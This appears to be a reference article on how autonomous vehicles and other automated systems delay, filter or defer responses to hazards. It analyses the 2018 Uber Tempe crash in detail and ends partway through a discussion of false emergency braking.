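# When Waiting Is the Danger: Hesitation, Action Suppression and Deferral in Time-Critical Autonomous Systems

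## What it means for an automated system to hold back

An automated system holds back when it waits, ignores certain signals, stops, or leaves a decision to a person instead of responding at once to a possible hazard. Engineers often build road vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and spacecraft to do this. The purpose is to prevent harm, but holding back can cause harm when the hazard is real and time is short.

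A self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when its radar picks up a strong echo from ahead. The echo could come from a stopped van or from an overhead steel sign, which returns much the same signal. If it is a van, the car must start braking within about a second to avoid a crash. If it is a sign, hard braking achieves nothing, and the driver behind may run into the car. Another second of readings would probably show which it is, but by then it would be too late to stop for a van.

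### Two errors and one threshold

A false alarm is the detection of a hazard that does not exist. A needless action is a physical response to a false alarm, such as braking hard for the sign. The two differ because a system can raise many false alarms and act on few of them. The opposite of a needless action is a missed action, in which the system fails to respond to a real hazard or responds too late. A late response counts as a missed action even if the system detected the hazard correctly.

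Many detectors reduce their readings to a score and respond when it passes a threshold. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, show the effect of moving that threshold. They fitted a golf cart with automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent. The cart's radar located an object, and software measured how much of the matching patch of the camera image was edges, since nearby obstacles tend to have many edges and empty road has few. One of the researchers labelled 317 patches by hand, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. The counts below for the lowest and highest thresholds follow from the error rates in the paper.

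| Share of edge pixels needed to confirm an obstacle | Obstacles missed, of 159 | Non-obstacles wrongly confirmed, of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 143 |
| 2.5% | 1 | 80 |
| 8% | 29 | 24 |
| 15% | 85 | 5 |

No setting brings both columns near zero. Akula and colleagues chose 2.5% because they considered a missed obstacle the worse error for an emergency brake. In 33 staged tests with a real threat, the cart braked every time. It also braked in all three staged tests without a real threat, in which the objects mostly stood near the cart's path but outside it.

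*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a braking rule for a simulated car that had the same problem. The initial rule triggered at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 sampled collision-free runs. Most of these false alarms came from cars parked along the kerb. When the camera viewed a parked car at an angle, the rectangle that the software drew around it extended past the wheels and into the planned path, even though the car posed no hazard. A better estimate of where a parked car ends would remove many of these false alarms without adding missed actions, so the trade-off between the two is fixed only for a given quality of evidence.

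A persistence filter makes a system wait for better evidence by requiring a detection to last for a set time or number of readings before the system acts on it. The golf cart, for instance, disregarded any radar track that had not appeared in three updates in a row. The backup brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) also requires several consecutive scans. In simulations of crossing traffic, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless runs, or 1.12%. But it braked in only 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided, missing almost a quarter of them. Its designers defend this balance on the grounds that the brake is a last resort, and that the car's main driving system should already have dealt with anything that stays in view for several scans. Their argument therefore depends on how reliably the main system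 does this.

The right threshold also depends on what the system does after crossing it. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, considers an occasional unnecessary warning tolerable, while groundless hard braking endangers following traffic. Designers of systems that intervene therefore lean towards doing nothing when in doubt. The same car can require less certainty to warn the driver of a hazard than to brake for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found this in a Ford that struck a stationary car in Philadelphia in 2024. The Ford's software requested a driver warning 0.2 seconds before impact but never requested emergency braking.

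### Four ways of holding back

Designers have four main ways to make a system hold back, and each has a recent example on the road:

- The system can delay its response. Uber's test vehicles withheld emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard, as one did just before it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.
- It can filter out a whole class of detections. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control in the Ford cars that the NTSB examined does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving.
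- It can ask a person. Waymo's driverless cars sometimes requested a human check before crossing junctions where the traffic lights had lost power.
- It can stop. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car halted in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew.

Uber used the term action suppression for a built-in period in which a system has detected a hazard but withholds its response. Action suppression begins after the software has accepted that a hazard exists, whereas a persistence filter delays that acceptance. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber introduced the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres.

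Filtering has a similar motive. Ford told investigators that at high speed, and so at long range, its sensors are more likely to mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles. Unlike a delay, which only postpones a response, perhaps for too long, a filter prevents the response for as long as it applies. In effect, the designer has accepted some missed actions in advance, for every car of that model, in return for fewer needless ones. Another function, such as automatic emergency braking, may still respond to the same object.

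Asking a person is a form of deferral, which means leaving a decision or action to a person instead of taking it automatically. In a takeover, a person in the vehicle resumes control, while in remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends answers or guidance without steering the car directly. The wait for remote assistance depends on how busy that person is. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Requests for confirmation bunched together and formed a backlog, and the late answers added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when it had fewer cars on the road, but a short wait for one car can become a long one when hundreds need the same answer at once.

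Stopping differs from the other forms of holding back because it is a physical action and may involve hard braking. It still counts as holding back because the system gives up its task instead of solving the problem.

### The time budget

Whether any of these pauses does harm depends on the time budget, which is the time between detecting a hazard and the last moment when a response can still prevent or reduce the harm. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) defines the last moment for preventing a crash with a "time-to-brake" threshold, when the car must start braking to miss the obstacle by a minimal safety distance. Braking after that moment can still make the crash less severe, so the budget for reducing harm is longer than the budget for preventing it.

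Four things draw on the budget in turn. The sensors need further readings to establish what and where the object is. The software must decide on a response. If the design calls for a person, that person has to notice, understand and act. Finally the machine has to carry out the response, and even brakes do not reach full force at once; in its own calculations for the Ford crashes the NTSB allowed 0.2 seconds for this. Written as a sum, prevention requires

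sensing + deciding + human response + physical build-up ≤ time budget.

At 20 m/s, a one-second delay anywhere in that chain adds 20 metres to the distance the car travels before braking starts. Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s², so that it stops in v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 metres once braking starts. Suppose also that sensing takes 0.3 seconds, deciding 0.1 and brake build-up 0.2, with no person involved.

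A one-second pause is harmless if the car detects the van at 60 metres but causes a collision if it detects the van at 50. At 60 metres, the car has 35 metres to spare, which gives it a budget of 1.75 seconds. The chain takes 0.6 seconds, or 1.6 seconds with the pause, so the car still stops 3 metres short of the van. At 50 metres, the budget falls to 1.25 seconds. Without the pause, the car stops with 13 metres left. With the pause, it has only 18 metres in which to brake and hits the van at about 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h.

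Speed also affects how much time there is to respond. On the curve where the Philadelphia crash happened, a driver could see the stopped car clearly from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away. The NTSB calculated that this left about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed of 71 mph, and would have left 7.9 seconds at the posted limit of 45 mph. At the lower speed, the car would also have needed much less road to stop.

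### Safe states

Holding back is harmless if the system can stay as it is while the doubt lasts. Engineers call a condition in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable risk a safe state. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually reach one easily, because it freezes when its power is cut. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, since it "cannot simply pull over to the side of the road", according to Aerospace Testing International.

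Some machines fall between these two because they can pause, but only for a while or only from some positions. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) describes an air taxi that halts and hovers when its safety software detects an obstacle that its main software has missed. Hovering avoids the collision, but the taxi must land eventually, and if the obstacle stays in its path a person has to step in. A two-legged robot is harder to stop safely, since it falls over when it loses power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to estimate, moment by moment, whether the robot can still reach a stable standing posture, and to trigger the stop while it still can.

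Systems without a nearby safe state need a different kind of engineering. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) surveys the vocabulary of fault tolerance. Usage varies, but a fail-safe system generally responds to a fault by moving to a defined safe state, while a fail-operational system keeps working despite the fault. The survey includes a point from the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that the safe state is a property of the system being controlled, not of the computer controlling it. Switching off a flight computer, for example, endangers the aircraft even though the computer itself is idle.

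Cars fall somewhere in the middle. A minimal risk condition is the stable stopped condition that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Austin incident, identifies the assumption behind this condition, which is that less motion means less risk, provided that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. "Minimal" means the least risk available, which may still be high for a car stopped in a motorway lane at night. A minimal risk condition is therefore not always a safe state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) follows Stolte and colleagues in making this distinction and notes that the condition "may exceed the accepted risk threshold".

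### Partial automation and automated driving systems

The two kinds of vehicle automation that matter here defer to different people. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to intervene. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, which was in use in the Philadelphia crash, is an example. An automated driving system, like the one in Waymo's cars, performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather.

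With partial automation, the designer can leave a hazard to the driver and stay within the system's specification, because responding to hazards remains the driver's job. A driverless car has no driver to fall back on. It can use remote assistance, but it has to avoid danger until the answer arrives. The Uber vehicle in Tempe mixed the two arrangements. It had a developmental automated driving system, but Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies.

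### Three views of when to act

One view is that a machine should wait before doing anything drastic, either to confirm the alarm or to let a person decide. Uber's pause and Waymo's confirmation checks both reflect this view.

Another view is that the machine should act automatically, but only at the last moment. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US fighter aircraft works this way. It warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and flies the recovery itself if the pilot does not respond. Its requirements, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sorts under "do no harm" and "do not interfere", include that the pilot must be able to interrupt the manoeuvre and that it must not start during a landing. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) explains that cars should act late because the earlier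 a brake comes on, the more likely it is that the situation would have changed without it.

Supporters of slowing down early want to avoid the dilemma where possible. A car that slows while its readings are still unclear has more time to take new ones, and if the alarm is false, a gentle slowdown does less harm than an emergency stop.

The disagreement is about whether a person can respond in the time available, whether the machine can safely stop where it is, and how many needless actions are worth accepting to prevent one missed action.

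## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running an automated driving system that Uber was developing, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to Newsday (2023), this was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle.

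Uber gave the NTSB the car's recorded data, and investigators used it to build a timeline of what the software detected, what it predicted and when it delayed acting. The one-second pause that made the crash well known began after most of the available time had passed.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, crossing from the car's left at a place with no crosswalk, and had reached the middle of the left-turn lanes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the car's path until she was almost there.

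| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
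| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the way; suppression ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the steering wheel |

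The changing labels impaired path prediction more than a single wrong label would have. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the goal assigned to its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

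Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right, and a line through her past positions would have led into the car's lane, but the software kept discarding those positions. When a label lasted for more than one reading, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software used the goal to predict, wrongly, that she would move along the left lane. This acted as an accidental persistence filter, because the software could register movement only in an object whose label stayed the same.

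A correct label might have helped. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their observed speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere without a crosswalk. Its operators told investigators that they often encountered such pedestrians, its training course included them, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

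1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a stationary object partly in the lane and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far to the right for the plan to work, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

The car lost speed over these seconds mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software had made a plan to slow down for the turn. During the second of suppression, the car's speed fell by 2.7 mph, a gentle deceleration of about 1.2 m/s². The NTSB could not establish whether the slowdown the software ordered 0.2 seconds before impact had started by the time Vasquez took the wheel. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

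### Five restraints on the car's brakes

Uber's design held back emergency braking in several ways, and they need separating because each had a different effect.

The best-known feature of Uber's system was its one-second pause. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing braking faster than the system's limits allowed. When the system detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second to guard against false alarms. According to the NTSB, the software could use that time to check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over.

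According to the NTSB's final report, the operator got no alert until the end of the one-second pause, 0.2 seconds before impact. This contradicts IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which states that the system alerted the driver as it suppressed the brakes. The pause was meant partly to give the operator time to step in, but the operator had to notice the danger unaided and could not know that the system was suppressing the brakes.

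The system also capped braking at 7 m/s², or 0.71 g. Police found in tests that the car could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road, so the cap excluded nearly a quarter of the available braking.

Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which acceleration or braking changes, to 5 m/s³. A low jerk limit makes for a smooth ride, but this one let braking rise by only 5 m/s² each second. Going from no braking to the 7 m/s² cap therefore took 1.4 seconds, longer than the whole emergency in Tempe, which lasted 1.2 seconds.

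The fourth restraint was a rule against braking hard only to make a crash less severe. If the danger remained after the pause, the software calculated whether it could still avoid the collision within its limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually.

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and collision warning whenever it was driving the car. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

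Together, the pause and the rule against softening a crash prevented hard braking for a real obstacle that stayed in place, rather than just delaying it. The pause began only if the car already needed more braking than its limits allowed, and another second of driving towards the obstacle could only increase the braking required. The software would then classify the crash as unavoidable and not brake hard. Emergency braking after a pause was possible only if the situation had eased in the meantime, for example because the other road user had moved away.

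Uber may have had a further motive. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort cite employees and internal documents for the claim that Uber turned off emergency braking features partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for about April 2018. The NTSB did not report this, but it is compatible with the false-alarm explanation, since a car that brakes hard for no reason would make a poor impression on a passenger.

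Uber also had some reason to worry about rear-end collisions. Between September 2016 and the crash, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not record how many of those followed needless braking.

### What each restraint cost

The figures that follow are this reference's own estimate, worked from the speeds in the NTSB's timeline. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Adding up the distance it covered between the recorded speeds puts it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If the brakes had at once delivered 0.92 g, or 9.02 m/s², the stopping distance would have been

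v²/2a = 19.31² / (2 × 9.02) ≈ 20.7 metres.

The car would have stopped 1.6 metres short of Herzberg. At the speed it was travelling, it covered that distance in less than a tenth of a second, so there was almost no time left to prevent the crash when the emergency began.

With a jerk limit, braking builds up gradually. After t seconds at a jerk of j, a car with initial speed v has lost jt²/2 of its speed and covered vt − jt³/6 metres. Once braking reaches the cap, the constant-deceleration formula applies to the remaining distance. The table gives the resulting impact speed.

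| Braking, counted from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Immediate, at the full 0.92 g | None; stops 1.6 m short |
| Immediate, at the 7 m/s² cap, with no jerk limit | About 17 mph |
| Immediate, with the 7 m/s² cap and a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| Immediate, with the 7 m/s² cap and the original jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| One-second pause, then the full 0.92 g | About 36 mph |
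| What happened | 39 mph |

Removing the pause alone would only have brought the alert and the gradual slowdown forward by a second. Even at 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not have avoided the collision within its limits, so the rule against braking to soften a crash would still have applied. If Uber had dropped that rule as well, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit would have kept the brakes from reaching even the braking cap in time.

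The pause still mattered. If Uber had removed every other restraint but kept the pause, the car would have started braking less than 4 metres from Herzberg and hit her at about 36 mph. The pause used up 1.0 of the 1.2 seconds that remained, and no brake could have slowed the car much in the other 0.2 seconds. Uber would have had to remove several restraints together to make much difference.

The estimates are rough, and some assumptions raise the impact speeds while others lower them. The rows with a jerk limit assume that the car was not already braking. Including its gentle slowdown for the turn lowers the 35 mph figure to about 30 mph and the 23 mph figure to about 22 mph. The full-braking case assumes that the brakes act instantly. Adding the 0.2-second delay that the NTSB used in its calculations for the Ford crashes changes the result from a stop to an impact at about 14 mph. None of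 the figures allows for Herzberg's movement, although a slower car would have arrived later and given her more time to get clear.

Two outside estimates from May 2018 fall within the same range. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes Todd Humphreys, who calculated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in its last 1.3 seconds, which matches steady braking at about 6.5 m/s². In *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, Brad Templeton (2018) estimated that hard braking would have stopped the car inches short of the pedestrian or let it just touch her. Templeton assumed a speed of 38 mph, which was too low, but the conclusion still holds for ideal braking from the speed that the NTSB later published.

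Recognising the danger sooner would have been a far easier way to prevent the crash. By the same arithmetic, the car could have stopped within its own limits, including its low limit on jerk, if it had begun braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. If it had correctly predicted her path at that moment, the car would have braked firmly but within its limits, with no need for an emergency response that the system would then suppress.

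Uber's simulation supports this. The company replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, which kept an object's past positions when its label changed. According to Uber, the newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Stopping in time from there would have required an average deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², little more than a third of the cap. Uber ran the test itself, on a crash whose details its engineers already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would have handled an unfamiliar case.

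### What Volvo's brakes might have done

Volvo also ran simulations of how the factory system would have responded. The company could not be sure how its sensors would have registered Herzberg's movements, so it modelled 20 variations in her walking speed and crossing angle. In each, the system recognised her as on a collision course at 50 metres. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds.

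The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations without help from the driver. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. In the successful runs, slowing down gave her time to walk out of the car's path, so it did not need to stop completely.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian moving in a straight line at constant speed. These assumptions are favourable for a night-time crash that involved a failure to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The system's pedestrian function was specified to work at up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed when braking would have started. The NTSB gives the function's maximum speed reduction before hitting a pedestrian as 28 mph. A car braking from 43 mph would then hit the pedestrian at 15 mph, so the three simulated impacts below 10 mph are better than the published specification would suggest.

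Physical tests offer some evidence that the factory system could have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had tested the same generation of Volvo technology in another model, which avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph. This evidence supports little more than the NTSB's conclusion that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

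Uber disabled Volvo's collision-avoidance system because of radar interference and conflicting brake commands, not because it feared false alarms. Volvo sold the system to the public and had already decided how many needless actions to accept. Uber later solved the interference and braking problems, but in the meantime, the NTSB observed, some of the new system's collision-avoidance abilities were worse than those of the system it had replaced.

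### Where the preliminary report differs

Many descriptions of the crash still follow the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, released in May 2018 and marked as subject to correction. It repeats Uber's statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" while the computer was driving, to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour, and does not mention a one-second pause. According to the final report, the system could brake at up to 7 m/s² in an emergency, but only after the pause and only if braking would prevent the collision.

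According to the preliminary account, the system was not designed to alert the operator. Investigators later established that it did sound an alert, but only after the pause, too late to help. The preliminary account also gives the moment of recognition as 1.3 seconds before impact and the threshold for an emergency as 6.5 m/s². The later figures are 1.2 seconds and 7 m/s². The preliminary account describes Herzberg as crossing where the street lights did not directly light the road, but investigators who went to the site at night found the lighting good enough for a driver to see her.

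The early wording made the two braking systems easy to confuse. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's automatic braking system had been disabled, and the UT Radionavigation Laboratory attributed the decision at 1.3 seconds to Volvo's system. In fact, Uber's software detected the emergency and withheld braking, while Volvo's system was off. The distinction matters for lessons about action suppression because disabling a safety system and building a delay into one are different decisions that need different remedies.

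### The operator and the NTSB's judgment

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes or so. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked back up about 1 second before it.

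The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The investigators started from the shape of the road. The car was coming out of a curve when radar first detected her, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet (74 metres) away, with Herzberg in plain view.

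That figure is, if anything, cautious, because it leaves at least two seconds for braking. A car travelling at 44 mph can stop in about 21 metres at 0.92 g, a distance it covers in little more than a second at that speed. Whether people who have been watching an automated system for a long time can use such a window is a question for research on driver response. The NTSB describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and regards the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

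An alert at the start of the pause would probably not have saved Herzberg. It would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, about 0.2 seconds before Vasquez looked up on her own. She then took almost a second to turn the wheel. Templeton estimated that a driver would need at least half a second to react to such an alert and would still have hit Herzberg, but perhaps slowly enough for her to survive. The early alert would have helped more if the operator had already been watching the road and covering the brake, as Uber's procedures required.

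The NTSB wrote that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since false alarms and missed objects can be expected in a system under development. It objected to combining this pause with a design that did not brake once a crash had become unavoidable, because the combination removed a layer of protection. It found that not braking in such cases increased the risk of testing on public roads, as did disabling the Volvo functions without fully replacing them.

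Whether a pause was reasonable therefore depended on what else could catch the mistake, and Uber had weakened those safeguards. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and that person had to watch the road and record events on a tablet. Uber seldom reviewed the footage from cameras pointed at its operators, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

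Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticises this list for leaving out the automated driving system. The software took more than four seconds to recognise the danger, did not prompt the operator to take over in time, and then waited another second by design. The formal list does omit the system, but the NTSB's separate findings cover the failure to predict Herzberg's path, the braking rule and the disabled Volvo system. The operator's inattention also explains less than it first appears to, because Uber had made one person the main safeguard when the hardest braking was needed, so any lapse by that person meant the whole system failed to act. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

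### The prosecution and Uber's changes

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reported that the offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour once she completed probation.

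Accounts of what she was looking at conflict. Shortly after the crash, she told investigators that she had been watching the car's interface and using neither of her phones. Records from the interface tablet showed no interaction at that time, and streaming records showed that her account was playing a television programme for the entire trip. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging application on a company phone on her knee. She pleaded guilty, so these accounts were never tested at trial. Her lawyer also argued that Uber shared the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee.

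Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed most of the design. It had shortened the pause in stages and then removed it. The system now braked in an emergency even if braking could only make the crash less severe, and Uber had raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The NTSB does not mention a change to the 7 m/s² cap. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority when both ordered the car to brake. The software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

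Uber told the NTSB that after removing the pause, it had seen no increase in false alarms or in hard braking caused by them. The pause was meant to prevent needless actions, so if that result held generally, it would suggest that the pause had prevented very few.

The conditions were much easier than in Tempe, however. Uber was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in earlier tests. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph needs about a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph. It can therefore let an uncertain object come much closer, and take more readings of it, before it has to brake hard. Uber had also improved the software's predictions, which would have reduced false alarms with or without the pause. Its report is good evidence that the new system could do without a pause at low speed, but it does not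 show how often the 2018 software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

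## The case for waiting: confirm the alarm or leave it to a person

Uber built in its one-second pause because it did not trust the software's alarms. The pause worked out badly in Tempe, but Uber had good reason to distrust the alarms. Real emergencies are rare and detectors make mistakes, so a machine that responds forcefully to every alarm will mostly respond to false ones. People who favour waiting want the machine either to check the alarm before it acts or to leave the decision to a person.

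### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a car meets a real emergency, in which only hard braking can prevent a crash, once in 10,000 hours of driving. Suppose also that its detector never misses an emergency but raises a false alarm once every 10 hours. In 10,000 hours it will raise one real alarm and 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/10,000 + 1/10) = 1/1,001.

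The figures are illustrative, but anyone who searches for something rare has the same problem. When the base rate (the frequency of real hazards) is low, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, because it has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a real one. If engineers cut false alarms to one per 100 hours, only one alarm in 101 would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, one in 11 would be.

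If a car braked hard at every alarm, an owner who drives an hour a day would experience about 36 unnecessary stops a year and a useful one about every 27 years. Many owners would presumably switch the feature off, and it would then prevent no collisions.

At these odds, even a crude check could spare the driver hundreds of needless stops for every emergency in which it delays braking, so a check that fits within the time available is well worth having. The odds alone do not prove that the car should wait, however. If a needless stop did less than a thousandth of the harm of a missed emergency, braking at every alarm would still be the better policy.

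### How a persistence filter works

The simplest check is to look again, as a persistence filter does. If a sensor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and the filter requires k readings in a row, the filter adds (k − 1) × 0.1 seconds after the first detection. Requiring three readings adds 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. Requiring eleven adds one second, in which it travels 20 metres.

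How many false alarms this removes depends on whether one false reading makes another more likely. At ten readings a second, one false reading every 10 hours is one in 360,000. If the readings were independent, waiting a tenth of a second for the next reading to confirm the alarm would reduce false alarms to one every 3.6 million hours, or about 400 years of non-stop driving.

Sensor errors seldom behave like that. An overhead steel sign that returns the same echo as a van will return nearly the same echo a tenth of a second later. The table shows how much such correlated errors weaken the filter. It starts with 1,000 false detections in 10,000 hours and assumes each has a fixed chance r of recurring at the next reading, so a share r^(k − 1) gets through. The last three columns use r = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

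| Readings required in a row | Added delay | False alarms left if detections last about 0.2 s | If they last about 1 s | If they last about 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 250 | 810 | 980 |
| 6 | 0.5 s | 31 | 590 | 951 |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 1 | 349 | 904 |

If the false detections are brief flickers, a one-second filter leaves about one false alarm for each real one, which makes an almost worthless alarm worth acting on. If they typically last ten seconds, the car uses up 20 metres of road while the filter waits and still has 904 false alarms. Designers therefore need to measure how long false detections last before they can tell whether a filter is worth its delay.

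A persistence filter can also delay the response to a real hazard longer than its designers intended. If a sensor registers a real obstacle in 95% of readings, the chance that it registers the obstacle in all of the next ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, a missed reading restarts the count. A looser rule, such as eight readings out of eleven, tolerates some gaps but lets more false detections through.

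A different kind of evidence is usually a better check than more of the same kind. The golf cart's designers used a camera to verify what the radar had found, because a sign that resembles a van on radar looks nothing like one to a camera. Different sensors can still fail together. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives the example of mud on a self-driving vehicle's sensors, which could make a clear road look full of obstacles. Mud can cover several sensors at once and will still be there at the next reading.

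Sometimes the car can resolve the doubt only by changing its viewpoint. As it approaches the overhead sign, the sign appears higher above the road until it is clearly not an obstacle. Extra readings from nearly the same spot add little, so the car has to use up some of its stopping distance to get a better view.

### The harm from needless action

The main reason to accept the delay of confirming an alarm is that needless actions injure people as well as annoy them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has opened several investigations into automatic emergency brakes that drivers say came on when the road ahead was clear.

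One investigation covers an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash and 13 an alleged injury. It also mentions one report with a fatality, although its table lists zero deaths. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of the false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by about 5 mph.

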